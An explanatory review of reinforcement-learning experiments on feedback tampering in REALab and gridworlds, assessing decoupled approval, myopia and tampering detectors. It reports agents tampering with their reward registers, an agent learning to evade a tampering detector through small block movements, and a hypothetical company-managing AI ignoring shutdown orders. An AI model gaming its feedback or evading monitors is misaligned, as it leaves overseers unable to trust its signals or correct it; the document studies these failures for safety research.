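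Replacing standard reinforcement learning with approval reduced tampering much more than decoupling did. Tampering fell from 78% for the standard agent to 6% for the decoupled policy-gradient agent. The switch to approval accounts for 60 of those 72 percentage points, and decoupling for the other 12. For Q-learning, the switch to approval accounts for 52 of 66 points.

It is also unclear which part of the change to approval caused the drop. Unlike the standard agent, which learns from rewards and takes future feedback into account, the approval agents learn from ratings by a network that can already play, and they optimise only for the present step. The policy-gradient agents also use PPO instead of R2D2, and the standard agent trained for three times as long. The behaviour of the approval agents suggests that the short horizon caused much of the drop, since they tampered when a register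 was near but made no detours to reach one. REALab had no agent that combined approval with a long horizon, so this explanation remains untested there.

Farquhar and colleagues later ran this missing comparison in a much simpler world. In their Camera Dropbox gridworld, the agent is meant to push one of two blocks into a hole. It earns 1 for each block that goes in and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a block going in. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one block and then pushing both into the hole. They gave every agent the same rewards and approval, and varied only how many steps ahead it optimised. The fully myopic agent pushed one block into the hole as intended. Agents with a long enough horizon blocked the camera and pushed both blocks in.

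This supports the view that myopia alone can prevent tampering, at least when tampering takes several steps of preparation. But when Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, because they could no longer rely on the approver for all their foresight. Even with a lot of noise, the agent still performed well without blocking the camera at some intermediate horizon.

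How much protection myopia offers depends on where the agent can tamper. Uesato and colleagues note that approval without decoupling may be enough if every opportunity to tamper is far from the best route through the task. They expect real uses of approval to involve much larger actions than those in REALab, such as an instruction that a lower-level controller carries out over many steps. People would find such actions more natural to rate than individual motor commands. But one such action could contain a whole tampering plan, from approaching the register to moving the block. A myopic agent would then have a reason to choose it, so decoupling would matter more than it did in Unlock Door.

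### How firm the numbers are

If the 5,000 evaluation episodes are independent, a measured tampering rate of 12% has a standard error of under half a percentage point. It is less certain whether a new training run would produce the same kind of agent, and more episodes from the same two networks cannot reduce that uncertainty. The effects of decoupling, at 12 and 14 percentage points, are several times larger than the reported variation between seeds. The standard agents' tampering rates varied far more between seeds than the other agents' did. They varied by 20% across three seeds, which Uesato and colleagues attribute to unstable training caused by the enormous returns these agents observe. The 78% figure is therefore imprecise, but variation of that size cannot explain the gap between the standard agent and all the others.

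*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) provides more statistical support for the finding that small agents learn to tamper when they can. It stated its predictions in advance and trained 20 agents in each of four conditions that allowed tampering. The agents had a homeostatic reward, which depends on keeping an internal quantity at a satisfactory level. All 80 agents tampered. Only 1 of 20 still solved the task in one condition and none did in another, compared with all 20 in each matching condition where agents could not tamper. These agents and rewards differ from REALab's, so the result doesn't make the 78% figure more precise, but it makes it less likely that REALab's standard agents tampered because of unlucky seeds. The paper did not test decoupled approval, and the evidence for that method's success in a 3D world still comes from very few training runs.

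### Harm without a motive

Uesato and colleagues also trained agents by imitation, teaching them to copy a demonstrator's actions instead of maximising a score. With secure feedback, these agents did well, earning 14.0 and tampering in 8% of episodes. When the demonstrations had to pass through a register, one version of the agent earned about half as much and the other about a quarter.

Uesato and colleagues attribute this largely to the design of the registers. Random movements often shift a block in a way that adds a constant to the feedback for the rest of the episode. An approval agent can cope with this because adding the same constant to every rating leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. But the imitation agents' register held the number of the action that the demonstrator would take. Adding a constant to that number makes it refer to a different action, so the agent learns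 to copy the wrong one. The imitation agents lost performance even though nothing rewarded them for disturbing the blocks. Secure feedback therefore matters even for an agent with no incentive to tamper, and part of the approval agents' resilience came from how the register encoded their feedback.

### The tampering detector

A more obvious remedy is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering, using labelled examples from episodes of standard agents and agents with secure feedback. They then trained a new standard agent, subtracting from its reward a penalty proportional to the network's estimate of the probability that it was tampering. The penalty reached the agent through the same register as the rest of its reward, so an agent that kept tampering could have overwritten the penalty. To prevent this, they ended the episode whenever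 the estimate exceeded 0.5.

In initial tests, the detector caught every episode in which a standard agent it had not seen before tampered, and it fired in 98% of all that agent's episodes. It never ended an episode of the agent with secure feedback. Adding the penalty to that second agent's training reduced its tampering from 6% to 2%, with a return of 14.4. The penalty could therefore teach an agent to avoid the registers, as long as the agent could not control the signal that delivered the penalty.

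With feedback passing through the register, the agent eventually learned to get around the detector. It tampered in 84% of episodes and earned a true return of 1.2, so it was no better than the standard agent without a detector. In 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering a termination. The standard agent moved one block to the desired position, but this agent spun back and forth between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time. The detector only delayed this outcome, since the agent took longer than the standard agent to learn to tamper.

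The earlier tests could not have revealed this weakness, because the unfamiliar agent had never trained against the detector and so had no reason to tamper in an unusual way. Training against the detector rewarded precisely the tampering that it missed. Uesato and colleagues point out that a perfect detector would remove this incentive, but one loophole is enough to restore it. They recommend combining detection with a method such as decoupled approval. The penalty can then discourage the tampering that the detector catches, while decoupling avoids reinforcing the rest.

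Another option is to keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to deploy the finished system. Because the experimenters in REALab can compare the true feedback with the observed feedback, they could reject any agent that tampers. But designers who have only the detector, and have also trained against it, might see it fire less and less often during training and conclude that the agent has stopped tampering, when it has actually learned to evade detection.

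## How much of the result the designers built in

We learn little from a result if the designers built a world where no other result was possible. In the two-action world that Uesato and colleagues used to illustrate their theorem, tampering yields an observed approval of 10 and honesty yields 1. The result is built in, since any ordinary learning algorithm that works at all will learn to tamper. REALab is harder to judge, because an untrained network has to discover, from a first-person view of a 3D room, that moving a block changes its feedback. Designers can also fix the direction of a result while leaving its size open.

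### Where the registers stand

Kumar and colleagues disclose that they tuned the difficulty of tampering by moving the registers nearer to the agent or farther away. Agents never discovered the distant registers. The standard agent's 78% tampering rate therefore depends partly on where the registers were placed. If they had been in a remote corner, the same algorithm would presumably have gathered apples and looked harmless.

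The finding still has value, because the purpose of the environment is to reveal a tampering incentive, and that incentive comes from an algorithm that maximises whatever number it reads off the blocks. Moving the registers closer only supplied the opportunity. But nobody should quote the 78% as the rate at which standard agents tamper, since the designers could have made it much lower by changing the layout.

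For the approval agents, register placement affects the most important comparison. These agents tampered only when a register lay along their route to the apples, so their tampering rates of 18% and 26% depend on how often the layout put one there. If every register had been well off the route, decoupling might have made no measurable difference. Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising too far from this comparison, because the effect of myopic optimisation probably varies with the task.

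Kumar and colleagues also designed the REALab tasks so that an agent can get a high score without touching the register blocks. The decoupled agents therefore never had to choose between scoring well and leaving the registers alone. In many real jobs, an agent can't avoid influencing its feedback. A personal assistant, for example, has to talk to the person who rates it, and almost anything it says may affect the ratings a little. If the REALab agent had needed to carry the blocks around to reach the apples, it would have corrupted its feedback all the time, even with no incentive to tamper.

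### How much tampering pays

The standard agents observed returns roughly 300 times the normal scale. In the Unlock Door task, an agent with secure feedback earned an average of 14.8, so the tampering agents observed something like 4,400. Ignoring discounting, an attempt to tamper is worth making if it succeeds about once in 300 tries, even if the agent forfeits everything it could have earned honestly. An agent that discovers tampering will hardly ever have a reason to go back to picking apples, so the open question was whether the agent would discover it.

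A smaller payoff could have changed the result. In an appendix, Uesato and colleagues work out how large a corruption has to be before it misleads an ordinary approval agent. Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest true approval and $a'$ some other action that makes a corrupt state more likely. Write $D$ for the increase in the probability of reaching that state, and $L$ for the amount that the state adds to the feedback. The agent will prefer $a'$ when

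$$L > \frac{\delta(s, a^*) - \delta(s, a')}{D}.$$

If the two actions differ by 1 in true approval and the worse one raises the chance of corruption by 0.1, the bonus has to exceed 10 for ordinary approval training to produce the worse action. In the two-action world, tampering always leads to the corrupt state, so $D$ is 1 and any bonus above 1 is enough. The designers chose 10, but with a bonus of 0.5, ordinary approval training would have produced the honest action and there would have been no tampering for decoupling to prevent.

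The designers made the same kind of choice in their 1,000 randomly generated worlds. They drew the corruption from a probability distribution, so that the amounts for the ten states add up to 1, and then multiplied them all by a large factor so that corruption would outweigh reward. The 35% success rate of ordinary approval training depends on that factor. With a factor close to zero, its success rate would have approached that of an approval agent in an uncorrupted world. The decoupled agents' 100% success rate was also built in, because each state in these worlds adds a fixed number to the feedback, and the theorem covers exactly that kind of corruption. Only noise or poor convergence could have made these agents fail.

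The corruption cancels only on average, so a larger bonus adds noise that makes the learning signal harder to pick out. The large bonus guaranteed that ordinary training would look bad, but it also made the test of decoupling harder than a small bonus would have.

### An approver that had already solved the task

In REALab, the approval came from the value network of an agent that Uesato and colleagues had already trained with secure feedback. That network learned from the true reward directly instead of reading it from the register blocks, which were still in the room. When an approval agent submitted an action, the network wrote to the register its estimate of the action's long-term value minus the average value of all available actions.

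So another agent had already learned the task before any approval agent began to train, and its knowledge of the best action in each situation was available at every step. The theorem assumes accurate approval, and Uesato and colleagues say that their synthetic signal meets this assumption. The decoupled policy-gradient agent earned 93% of what the approver's own agent had earned, and decoupled Q-learning earned 80%. These figures show that good advice can pass through a corruptible channel without much loss. They are not evidence that a decoupled agent would do well with a mediocre approver, because the experiment did not include one.

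The network also gave more detailed feedback, and more of it, than a human supervisor could. By definition, approval only has to rate better actions above worse ones, but the network supplied numerical values, from which the agent could learn how much each choice mattered. Most agents trained for about 100 million steps, and a person giving one rating per second would need more than three years without a break to produce that many. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms need a lot of data, but add that many of the runs stopped improving well before the end. They also point to other approval-based methods that learned the Atari game Bowling, or simple levels in Minecraft, from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but nobody tested those methods against tampering.

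The approver was less than ideal in one respect, because its ratings approximated the value of an action assuming the agent would play perfectly afterwards. Ratings that accounted for the agent's mistakes would be more useful to an agent that is still learning. For example, a shortcut along the edge of a pit is a good choice only for someone who won't stumble. Uesato and colleagues note that ratings that account for mistakes would have to change as the agent improved, and that people might find it unnatural to give them. They leave the question of how much this matters to future work.

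Using a network to produce the ratings also restricted the kinds of tampering that were possible. An agent in REALab can move the blocks that carry the ratings, but it cannot change how the network arrives at them. The experiments therefore include nothing equivalent to the example that motivates both papers, an assistant that alters its user's preferences.

### What a two-block register cannot do

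The most telling design choice is the register, which encodes a number as the distance between two blocks. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can therefore shift its feedback by some offset by moving the blocks, but cannot raise the feedback for chosen actions only. The blocks hold one number at a time and don't record which action it rates. If the agent throws the base block far enough to add 50, it adds 50 to the rating of whatever action it asks about next, and to the one after that.

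That is very nearly additive, query-independent corruption, the only kind for which the theorem guarantees that decoupling works. With two blocks, an agent would find it very hard to produce the self-aggrandizing kind that can defeat decoupling. The designers tested the method in a world whose main object produces nearly the kind of corruption their theorem already covered.

Uesato and colleagues say that the assumption does not hold in REALab, but they suspect that decoupled approval may avoid tampering there anyway. They don't spell out where REALab departs from the assumption, but one departure arises because decoupled agents send their queries through a register too. If an agent disturbs that register, the approver rates a different action from the one the learning algorithm recorded, and the resulting error depends on the query.

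REALab breaks the theorem's assumption in its details but respects it in its main mechanism, so the success of decoupling there shows that the method works modestly beyond the conditions the theorem covers. The method could have failed, because learning with neural networks can go wrong in many ways, and decoupled Q-learning did tamper at twice the baseline rate. But the environment contained little of the corruption that would have tested the theory itself.

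REALab's simulator could have supported a harder test, in which the register had a separate pair of blocks for each action and each rating appeared on the pair for the action being rated. An agent could then have pushed apart only the blocks for "throw", for example, and raised the observed approval of throwing without changing any other rating. REALab as built could not test whether decoupled agents would have tampered in this way.

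### Repairs between episodes

Like most simulated worlds for reinforcement learning, these reset at regular intervals. In Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, every episode begins from the starting configuration and lasts at most 100 steps. REALab's registers are also intact at the start of each episode.

Resets undo accidental damage between episodes, so the agents never had to train with a permanently broken feedback channel. Even the agent with secure feedback disturbed the blocks past the threshold in 6% of episodes. If each of those accidents had done permanent damage, and if they occurred independently, the chance of an undamaged register after 50 episodes would have been less than 5%. A decoupled agent might have coped with some of this damage, since a constant offset doesn't change how it ranks its actions, but probably not with a block wedged behind a door.

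The convention of repairing the register between episodes also shaped the standard agent's problem. The agent had to tamper again in every episode, which gave it thousands of chances to practise and let the experimenters measure how often it tampered. Without repairs, they could have recorded only when the register stopped working.

### Seek-Avoid

Uesato and colleagues ran a second REALab task, Seek-Avoid, in which the agent gathers objects with positive reward and avoids those with negative reward. The results, reported in an appendix, suggest a noticeably different view of what decoupling contributes.

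| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 68% | 1.6 |
| Approval Q-learning | 1% | 10.0 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no importance-sampling correction | 1% | 11.6 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 3% | 13.4 |
| Approval policy gradient | 1% | 14.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 1% | 13.7 |
| Secure feedback | 1% | 14.1 |

The standard agent behaved much as it had in Unlock Door, so the finding does not depend on a single task. The approval agents rarely tampered with the registers, with or without decoupling. Decoupled Q-learning had the highest tampering rate among them, but the difference between 3% and 1% is within the variation the paper reports between training runs. Of the two policy-gradient approval agents, the one without decoupling earned slightly more. Decoupled Q-learning earned 3.4 more than approval Q-learning, but approval Q-learning on this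 task was the one case where returns differed by more than 1 between runs, so its return of 10.0 is less certain than the other figures.

Uesato and colleagues attribute the low rates to a change of approver. In Unlock Door the approver was tampering-agnostic: it neither rewarded nor punished interference with the registers. For Seek-Avoid they trained the approver to avoid tampering by penalising it whenever the true and observed rewards diverged. They mention that tampering-agnostic approvers often tampered on this task, as did agents trained on those approvers' ratings. They give no figures for those runs and do not report the decoupled agents separately.

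An approver trained on secure rewards gains nothing by tampering, but it can still register as tampering because the measure counts any large disturbance of the blocks. An agent that is indifferent to the blocks may knock into them constantly if they are in its way, and an agent that learns from such an approver learns to do the same. Decoupling does not prevent this, because it makes the agent do what the approver approves of, and this approver does not disapprove of disturbing the blocks.

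It is less obvious why a disapproving approver was enough for the agents without decoupling. In principle, such an agent could throw a block and overwrite the bad rating with a good one in the same step. Uesato and colleagues offer two explanations. The approver's preferences may have kept the agents away from places where they could tamper, which would be enough to stop a myopic agent. Or the disapproval may only have made tampering harder to discover. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, but if it is the second, a longer or more exploratory search might have discovered tampering.

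The approver's aversion to tampering also came from information that a real designer would lack. The experimenters calculated the penalty by comparing the true reward with the observed reward at every step. Anyone who could do that outside a simulation would have a perfect tampering detector and could use it directly. Leike and colleagues had warned in 2017 that an agent trained "by peeking at" the hidden performance function would not count as progress on their gridworlds. The Seek-Avoid agents never saw the true reward themselves, but their approver's penalty was calculated from it.

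The evidence that decoupling reduces tampering in a 3D world therefore comes from one task out of two. In the other, Seek-Avoid, a different remedy had already removed the tampering that decoupling was supposed to prevent. The Seek-Avoid result is consistent with the theory but could hardly have contradicted it, because decoupling had almost nothing left to improve.

### Does tampering in REALab arise from physics?

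Kumar and colleagues argue that REALab improves on earlier test worlds, where designers coded tampering by hand, because tampering in REALab arises from the simulation's general physics. They compare REALab with the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues and with a 2019 study by Majha and colleagues of wireheading, an older name for an agent taking control of its own reward signal.

In the tomato-watering world, the opportunity to tamper is hand-coded. The agent waters plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. One cell of the grid contains a bucket, and the program makes every plant look watered while the agent stands there. An agent that stays in that cell gets the maximum reward, so the designers had in effect made tampering the best policy. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms,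 A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to use the bucket. They write that failure on problems of this kind is "to be expected", since neither algorithm has any mechanism for dealing with them. They even had to tune the algorithms quite a bit to get them to maximise the visible reward well.

Everitt and colleagues' rocks-and-diamonds world is even more explicit. Its reward function multiplies the number of rocks and the number of diamonds in the goal area by separate weights. Two tiles hold these weights, and stepping on a tile flips its weight between −1 and +1. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the intended weights (+1 for diamonds, −1 for rocks) give a reward of −1, while setting both to +1 gives 3. Everitt and colleagues' claim about what an optimal agent would do in this world follows by calculation. They use the example to illustrate a proof and don't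 present it as an experiment.

They also point out that the mathematics of such a world doesn't by itself mark any action as tampering. An action counts as tampering only because the designers interpret certain tiles as the agent's reward function. Leike and colleagues face the same difficulty with the bucket. They ask how the agent is supposed to know that the cell only changes what it sees, when for all it can tell the cell might turn on a sprinkler.

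REALab builds in less of the result. The blocks obey the same rules as every other object in the room, and no code connects a particular action to a bonus. The designers did not have to list the ways of tampering in advance, and the agents could push, carry or throw the blocks, or invent another method. The definition of tampering is also less arbitrary, because the feedback function writes a definite number and anyone can check whether the agent later reads a different one.

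Physics accounts for only part of the result. The designers chose to have the learning algorithm take its reward from the distance between two loose blocks. They left the blocks unprotected and within reach, and allowed them to display numbers far larger than the reward from any apple. They also chose a register whose physics limits tampering to offsets. These choices determined whether an agent can tamper and whether tampering increases its reward, while the physics determines how it tampers.

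A hand-coded world can also leave part of the result undetermined. In another of the gridworlds, the agent has to pass a cell that halts it half the time, and it can disable the interruption by stepping on a button. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to it. Theory had predicted this difference, but it came from the algorithms, not the layout of the grid. It also depended on Rainbow learning from the action that the interruption imposed on it, which required Leike and colleagues to change their code slightly.

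### Findings that nobody wrote in

Several of the results in REALab did not follow from the way the designers had built the world. The clearest example is that the agent learned to evade the tampering detector by moving both blocks a little at a time, a technique that nobody had programmed or suggested. It could well have responded to the penalty by giving up on the registers and gathering apples. The evasion was possible because the environment's general physics lets the blocks move in countless ways, and the detector could miss some of them. A detector for the bucket would only have to check whether the agent was standing in one particular cell, so the agent could not have learned to evade it, however long it trained.

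The approval agents' opportunism is a more mixed case. Anyone who understood myopic optimisation could have predicted the general pattern, though the prediction might have been wrong. The theory also did not determine how little the tampering would harm the policy-gradient agent.

The confounding failure, in which decoupled Q-learning without its importance-sampling correction usually learned to tamper, occurred in the simplest world. Uesato and colleagues describe it as perhaps surprising, since that world satisfied their assumption about corruption. Toy worlds can make such failures easier to explain. This one was small enough for them to trace the cause through the learned values step by step, whereas the same failure in a large network might have been mistaken for noise.

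The imitation agents' poor results were also unplanned. The designers blamed them largely on how the register encoded actions, and said they meant to fix the encoding in later work.

### The case for contrived demonstrations

Researchers who build such worlds answer the charge of contrivance by arguing that an artificial demonstration can still serve its purpose. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a report on experiments with language models, compares such set-ups to model organisms in biology. Biologists study some processes in an organism that is easier to work with, hoping that what they learn will transfer, and alignment researchers do the same with misaligned models in controlled settings. Anthropic (2026) similarly acknowledges that the results of its simulations of models from several developers are what its researchers find when they actively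 look for misalignment under controlled conditions.

A contrived environment is enough to refute some claims. If someone maintains that standard deep reinforcement learning has no tendency to tamper, a single counterexample refutes the claim, however long the experimenters spent designing the environment. Similarly, engineers choose the wall and the speed for a crash test, but the car's failure still reveals something about the car. Leike and colleagues say that their own suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove its absence.

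This defence supports some of REALab's results better than others. Moving the registers closer and letting the blocks display huge numbers made tampering easier to find and more rewarding. Such choices are legitimate in a search for failures, and the standard agent's failure still proves that tampering can occur, though its exact rate depends on the design. Other choices made it easier for decoupled approval to succeed. The approver had already mastered the task, the agent lost nothing by ignoring the registers, and the blocks could shift all ratings together but could not favour one action. These choices weaken the positive result for decoupled approval, and the comparison with model organisms does not resolve that problem.

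## From small trained agents to capable ones: which inferences hold

### The unit-test argument

Kumar and colleagues treat REALab as a unit test, not as a way to predict how often a capable system will tamper. They argue that a failure should make developers extremely wary of deploying a design in settings where it could tamper, but that a success guarantees little. A design that tampers in REALab could still play chess safely on a computer whose scoring code it cannot reach.

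The case for taking failures in REALab seriously depends on the premise that avoiding tampering is no harder there than in reality. Kumar and colleagues admit that this judgement is subjective. They defend it by asking whether common remedies could work in REALab but fail elsewhere. Tampering is easier to detect in REALab, because there are far fewer ways to disturb a pair of blocks than to distort a country's economic statistics. Isolating the feedback is easier too, since designers can put the blocks out of reach, whereas a personal assistant has to talk to the person who rates it. A remedy that fails in REALab therefore deserves little trust elsewhere.

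These comparisons check only for designs that pass in REALab and later tamper. REALab also seems likely to produce some false alarms, failing designs that would have behaved well in use, because its blocks are unprotected, sit near the apples and can display enormous values. A real rating form usually has a maximum score, and a company can restrict access to its records and check them for changes. A design might therefore tamper in REALab but not in a deployment with ordinary security.

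Nothing in training rewarded imitation agents for disturbing the blocks, but they still did badly in REALab, largely because of how the register encoded actions. This result was close to a false alarm, and a developer who treated every failure as disqualifying would have rejected imitation learning because of a fault in the test environment.

Defenders of the unit test can reply that it is supposed to make tampering easy. A design that tampers only when it is easy still has an incentive to tamper, and a more capable successor may find harder forms of tampering easy too. REALab's result for standard reinforcement learning could then be right about a later system even if it is a false alarm about a present one. This reply does not cover the imitation agents, which had no such incentive. Developers therefore need to find out why a design failed before they reject it.

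### What a pass and a failure are worth

Failing a test can be more informative than passing it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of 1,000 candidate methods are safe, meaning they would not lead to tampering in their intended use, and that 95% of the safe methods and 60% of the unsafe ones pass the test. Then 475 safe methods and 300 unsafe ones pass, so a pass raises confidence in a method's safety from 50% to 475/775, or about 61%. Among the methods that fail, 25 are safe and 200 are unsafe, so a failure lowers confidence from 50% to 25/225, or about 11%.

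A safe method is only about 1.6 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, but an unsafe method is 8 times as likely to fail as a safe one. The table shows how this asymmetry depends on the assumed rates. All the figures are invented, and confidence starts at 50% in every row.

| Invented test | Safe methods that pass | Unsafe methods that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
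|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Misses nearly all unsafe methods | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Raises many false alarms | 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |
| Very hard to pass | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

If the test passes nearly all unsafe methods, a pass is almost no evidence of safety, and a failure is weaker evidence of danger than if the test caught more of them. If it also fails many safe methods, neither result changes confidence much. If the test is very hard to pass, a pass becomes more informative than a failure, because it is strong evidence of safety while a failure leaves more doubt about whether the method is unsafe. The unit-test argument therefore holds only if REALab rarely fails safe methods.

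Nobody knows which row best describes REALab. To estimate the rates, researchers would need a set of methods that developers had tried both in REALab and in real deployments. Confidence after a pass also depends on the starting confidence. If only 10% of candidate methods were safe, a pass in the original example would raise confidence to 15%.

Repeating the test helps only if each run could reveal something new. In the original example, five independent passes would raise confidence from 50% to about 91%. But five training runs in the same room, with the same two-block registers, are not independent in this sense. A method that is unsafe only because it encourages an agent to win approval for one particular kind of action may pass all five, since the blocks can hardly represent that form of tampering.

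### Incentive and capability

Inferring how capable agents will behave from small ones depends on distinguishing an agent's incentive to tamper from its ability to do so. Researchers extrapolate the incentive to stronger agents, but they do not extrapolate the tampering rate.

Uesato and colleagues define good incentives in two ways. An algorithm has aligned convergence incentives if its policies settle, with probability 1, on a policy that chooses the actions the approver prefers. It has aligned update incentives if the average update never makes the agent's choices worse by the approver's standard. For every state $s$ and every step $t$,

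$$\mathbb{E}_{k \sim \pi_{\bar\theta_{t+1}}}[\delta(s,k)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{k \sim \pi_{\theta_t}}[\delta(s,k)],$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the policy's current parameters and $\bar\theta_{t+1}$ for the average of the parameters after the next update. Neither definition mentions the size of the network or the agent's skill, which is why a result about incentives might still hold for much larger systems.

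An inference from a small trained agent to a capable one holds only if developers keep the relevant parts of the algorithm the same. Decoupled Q-learning used the same feedback function with and without its importance-sampling correction, yet in the two-action world one version learned honesty and the other usually learned to tamper. Uesato and colleagues conclude that the feedback function alone does not determine what an algorithm optimises. Many deep reinforcement learning systems also combine several training objectives, which makes their overall incentives harder to work out.

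An agent's capability and its ability to tamper can also grow together. To help its user, a personal assistant has to predict how they will respond to what it shows them, and it could use the same predictions to manipulate them. In REALab, by contrast, an agent can master apple-gathering without learning that the register blocks move. Kumar and colleagues consider this a limitation of the platform. This limitation suggests that results from REALab underestimate how readily an agent with a more social job would learn to tamper.

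Both definitions of incentives leave out exploration (what an agent tries during training) and generalisation (how it behaves in situations it did not train on). Several of the main objections to extrapolating from REALab concern exploration or generalisation.

### Tampering by accident and tampering by reasoning

REALab's agents learn by trial and error, so they discover tampering by disturbing a register block and observing a higher number. A capable agent could infer that its feedback is stored in a file, or depends on a person's mood, before interfering with either. This strengthens REALab's warning about standard reinforcement learning. Distance kept some small agents from discovering the registers, but it might not stop an agent that can plan a route to something it has never touched.

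The ability to reason might help decoupled approval. Rohin Shah made this point in his 2020 assessment with the example of an assistant that writes its user's satisfaction ratings to a file and learns from the file. Ordinary training gives the assistant an incentive to overwrite the file with perfect scores. With decoupled approval, the user rates the proposal to overwrite the file independently of whether the assistant is overwriting it at that moment. Shah thinks this requires little of the user, who only has to notice that overwriting the file does not help with the assistant's job.

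Shah liked the decision to rely on an overseer, because information about what counts as tampering has to come from somewhere. His reservation about agents that discover tampering by accident while exploring applies less to an agent that reasons in advance. Such an agent could consider overwriting the file, find no reason to do it, and never try. Removing the incentive might therefore prevent tampering better in a superintelligent system than in a small one.

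This depends on what the reasoning agent is trying to achieve. Decoupling removes the incentive to tamper from the learning algorithm, but it would not stop an agent that already wanted high readings for their own sake. In the earlier two-action world, decoupled training does not favour tampering, because the bonus of 10 raises the ratings of both actions equally. But when an agent that wants high readings asks about the honest action, it observes 11 if it tampers and 1 if it does not, so it has a reason to tamper. This last point follows from the arithmetic of the example and is not a result from the paper.

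### When a single act is too many

An agent that learns by trial and error may still tamper once while exploring, and Shah warned that even a single act can be unacceptable. REALab could not test this case because its registers worked again in every new episode.

Rare accidents become likely over a long training run. Suppose an agent takes a random action on 1% of steps, and one in 100 random actions would permanently disable its feedback. With these invented numbers, the risk is 1 in 10,000 per step, and the chance of at least one such accident in 10,000 steps is 63%. Most of the REALab agents trained for about 100 million steps.

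Decoupled approval can still work after permanent corruption that only adds a constant to every later rating. But Uesato and colleagues point out that if corruption replaces every rating with one fixed value, the ratings carry no information. A file that always reports perfect satisfaction has this effect. The ratings could then no longer correct the agent's behaviour, however little it had learned by that point.

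One possible protection is to collect the rating before the agent acts. Uesato and colleagues describe such a scheme, human-in-the-loop approval, to explain the intuition behind their own method, decoupled approval. The agent sends a supervisor a text description of a proposed action and waits for a score before acting. The designers could also make the agent do nothing if the score is too low, which would block a bad action the first time the agent proposed it. Uesato and colleagues call the scheme impractical because a person has to respond before every step. Decoupled approval lets the supervisor respond at their own pace, but it can't stop an action before the agent takes it.

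Another protection is to learn which actions are dangerous in an environment where mistakes do no harm. *Learning to be Safe* by Srinivasan and colleagues, also discussed in Shah's newsletter, uses such an environment to train a network that estimates the probability that an action will eventually break a safety constraint. The agent's real training then excludes any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. A toy tampering world could in principle provide the safe environment. But Shah reports that the agents still often committed hundreds of violations, or about 1% of the number of training steps, which would be far too many if a single one could disable the feedback. The risk estimates must also stay accurate in a new environment, which is itself a problem of external validity.

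Designers can also train the agent on recorded data before it acts, so that it has little or no opportunity to influence its feedback. Kumar and colleagues expect realistic projects to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which would give the agent that opportunity again.

### Different behaviour after training

An agent that never tampers during training may still do so later. Kumar and colleagues note that corrupt feedback can closely match true feedback on the training examples and then diverge from it in deployment. They warn that if the trained network itself searches for ways to reach a goal, its behaviour could change dramatically when the two diverge.

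Kumar and colleagues' most extreme example, which draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an AI that manages a large company and receives its reward from the owners. The AI also manages the automated tools that the owners increasingly rely on to understand the business. The reported results improve for a while. Then the AI finds that it can control the tools and the company's physical assets directly, and ignores the owners' commands, including orders to shut down. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues considered such a system very foreign to existing technology, but they thought any complete solution to tampering should cover the possibility.

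REALab offers little evidence about how an agent would behave with new abilities or in different surroundings, because it evaluated agents on the tasks they had trained for. A pass shows only that training produced an agent that left the registers alone in that setting.

The same uncertainty applies to failures. A standard agent that drags one of two blocks may have learned only a narrow motor habit. If its designers replaced the blocks with a different kind of register, the habit might be useless and the agent would have to learn to tamper again, though training could still give it an incentive to do so.

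Toy worlds could help answer part of this question. Kumar and colleagues also built registers that store a number in the position of a single block or in an object's orientation. Researchers could train an agent with one kind of register and test it with another, or train it with the registers out of reach and then move them closer. For the theory, Uesato and colleagues suggest starting with linear function approximation, in which the algorithm estimates values as weighted sums of features instead of storing a separate value for each state. Learning in one state then affects behaviour in others, but the mathematics remains fairly simple.

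### Turner's objection: reward may not become the goal

Many arguments about tampering assume that a capable agent trained on reward will try to obtain reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes this, arguing that deep reinforcement learning will generally not produce reward optimizers. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and, when it can either get reward or complete the task but not both, reliably chooses reward. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward.

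His argument starts from how training works. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations for recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. The robot may later learn that the button exists and that pressing it would change its own network, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to seek the button. Pressing it would also train the robot to press the button instead of clearing rubbish, so a robot whose plans aim at clearing rubbish has a reason to leave the button alone.

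Turner rejects two common arguments that trained agents will seek reward. The first cites theorems proving that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward. Those theorems assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive, since an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The second argument is that training selects agents for high reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for whatever goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training rooms, training favours agents that head for red objects as strongly as agents that seek reward.

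Turner's account is consistent with the tampering in REALab. He accepts that an agent that hits the reward button while exploring will become more likely to hit it again, and he recommends keeping the button away from the agent until it can foresee the consequences. REALab's standard agents had blocks within reach and learned to move them. Turner would dispute extending this result to a capable agent that learned its job without touching the register, because on his account such an agent would not normally go looking for it.

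A 2023 note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a model of the world. REALab's standard agent used Q-learning, so its 78% tampering rate is outside that scope. Turner also accepts that AIXI, the theoretical planner behind the delusion-box argument, would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that real training leads towards anything like AIXI. In a 2025 comment, he conceded that he had overlooked an important fact about language models, which is that they can already represent the idea of reward when reinforcement learning begins. Training might therefore strengthen reward-directed computations from the start.

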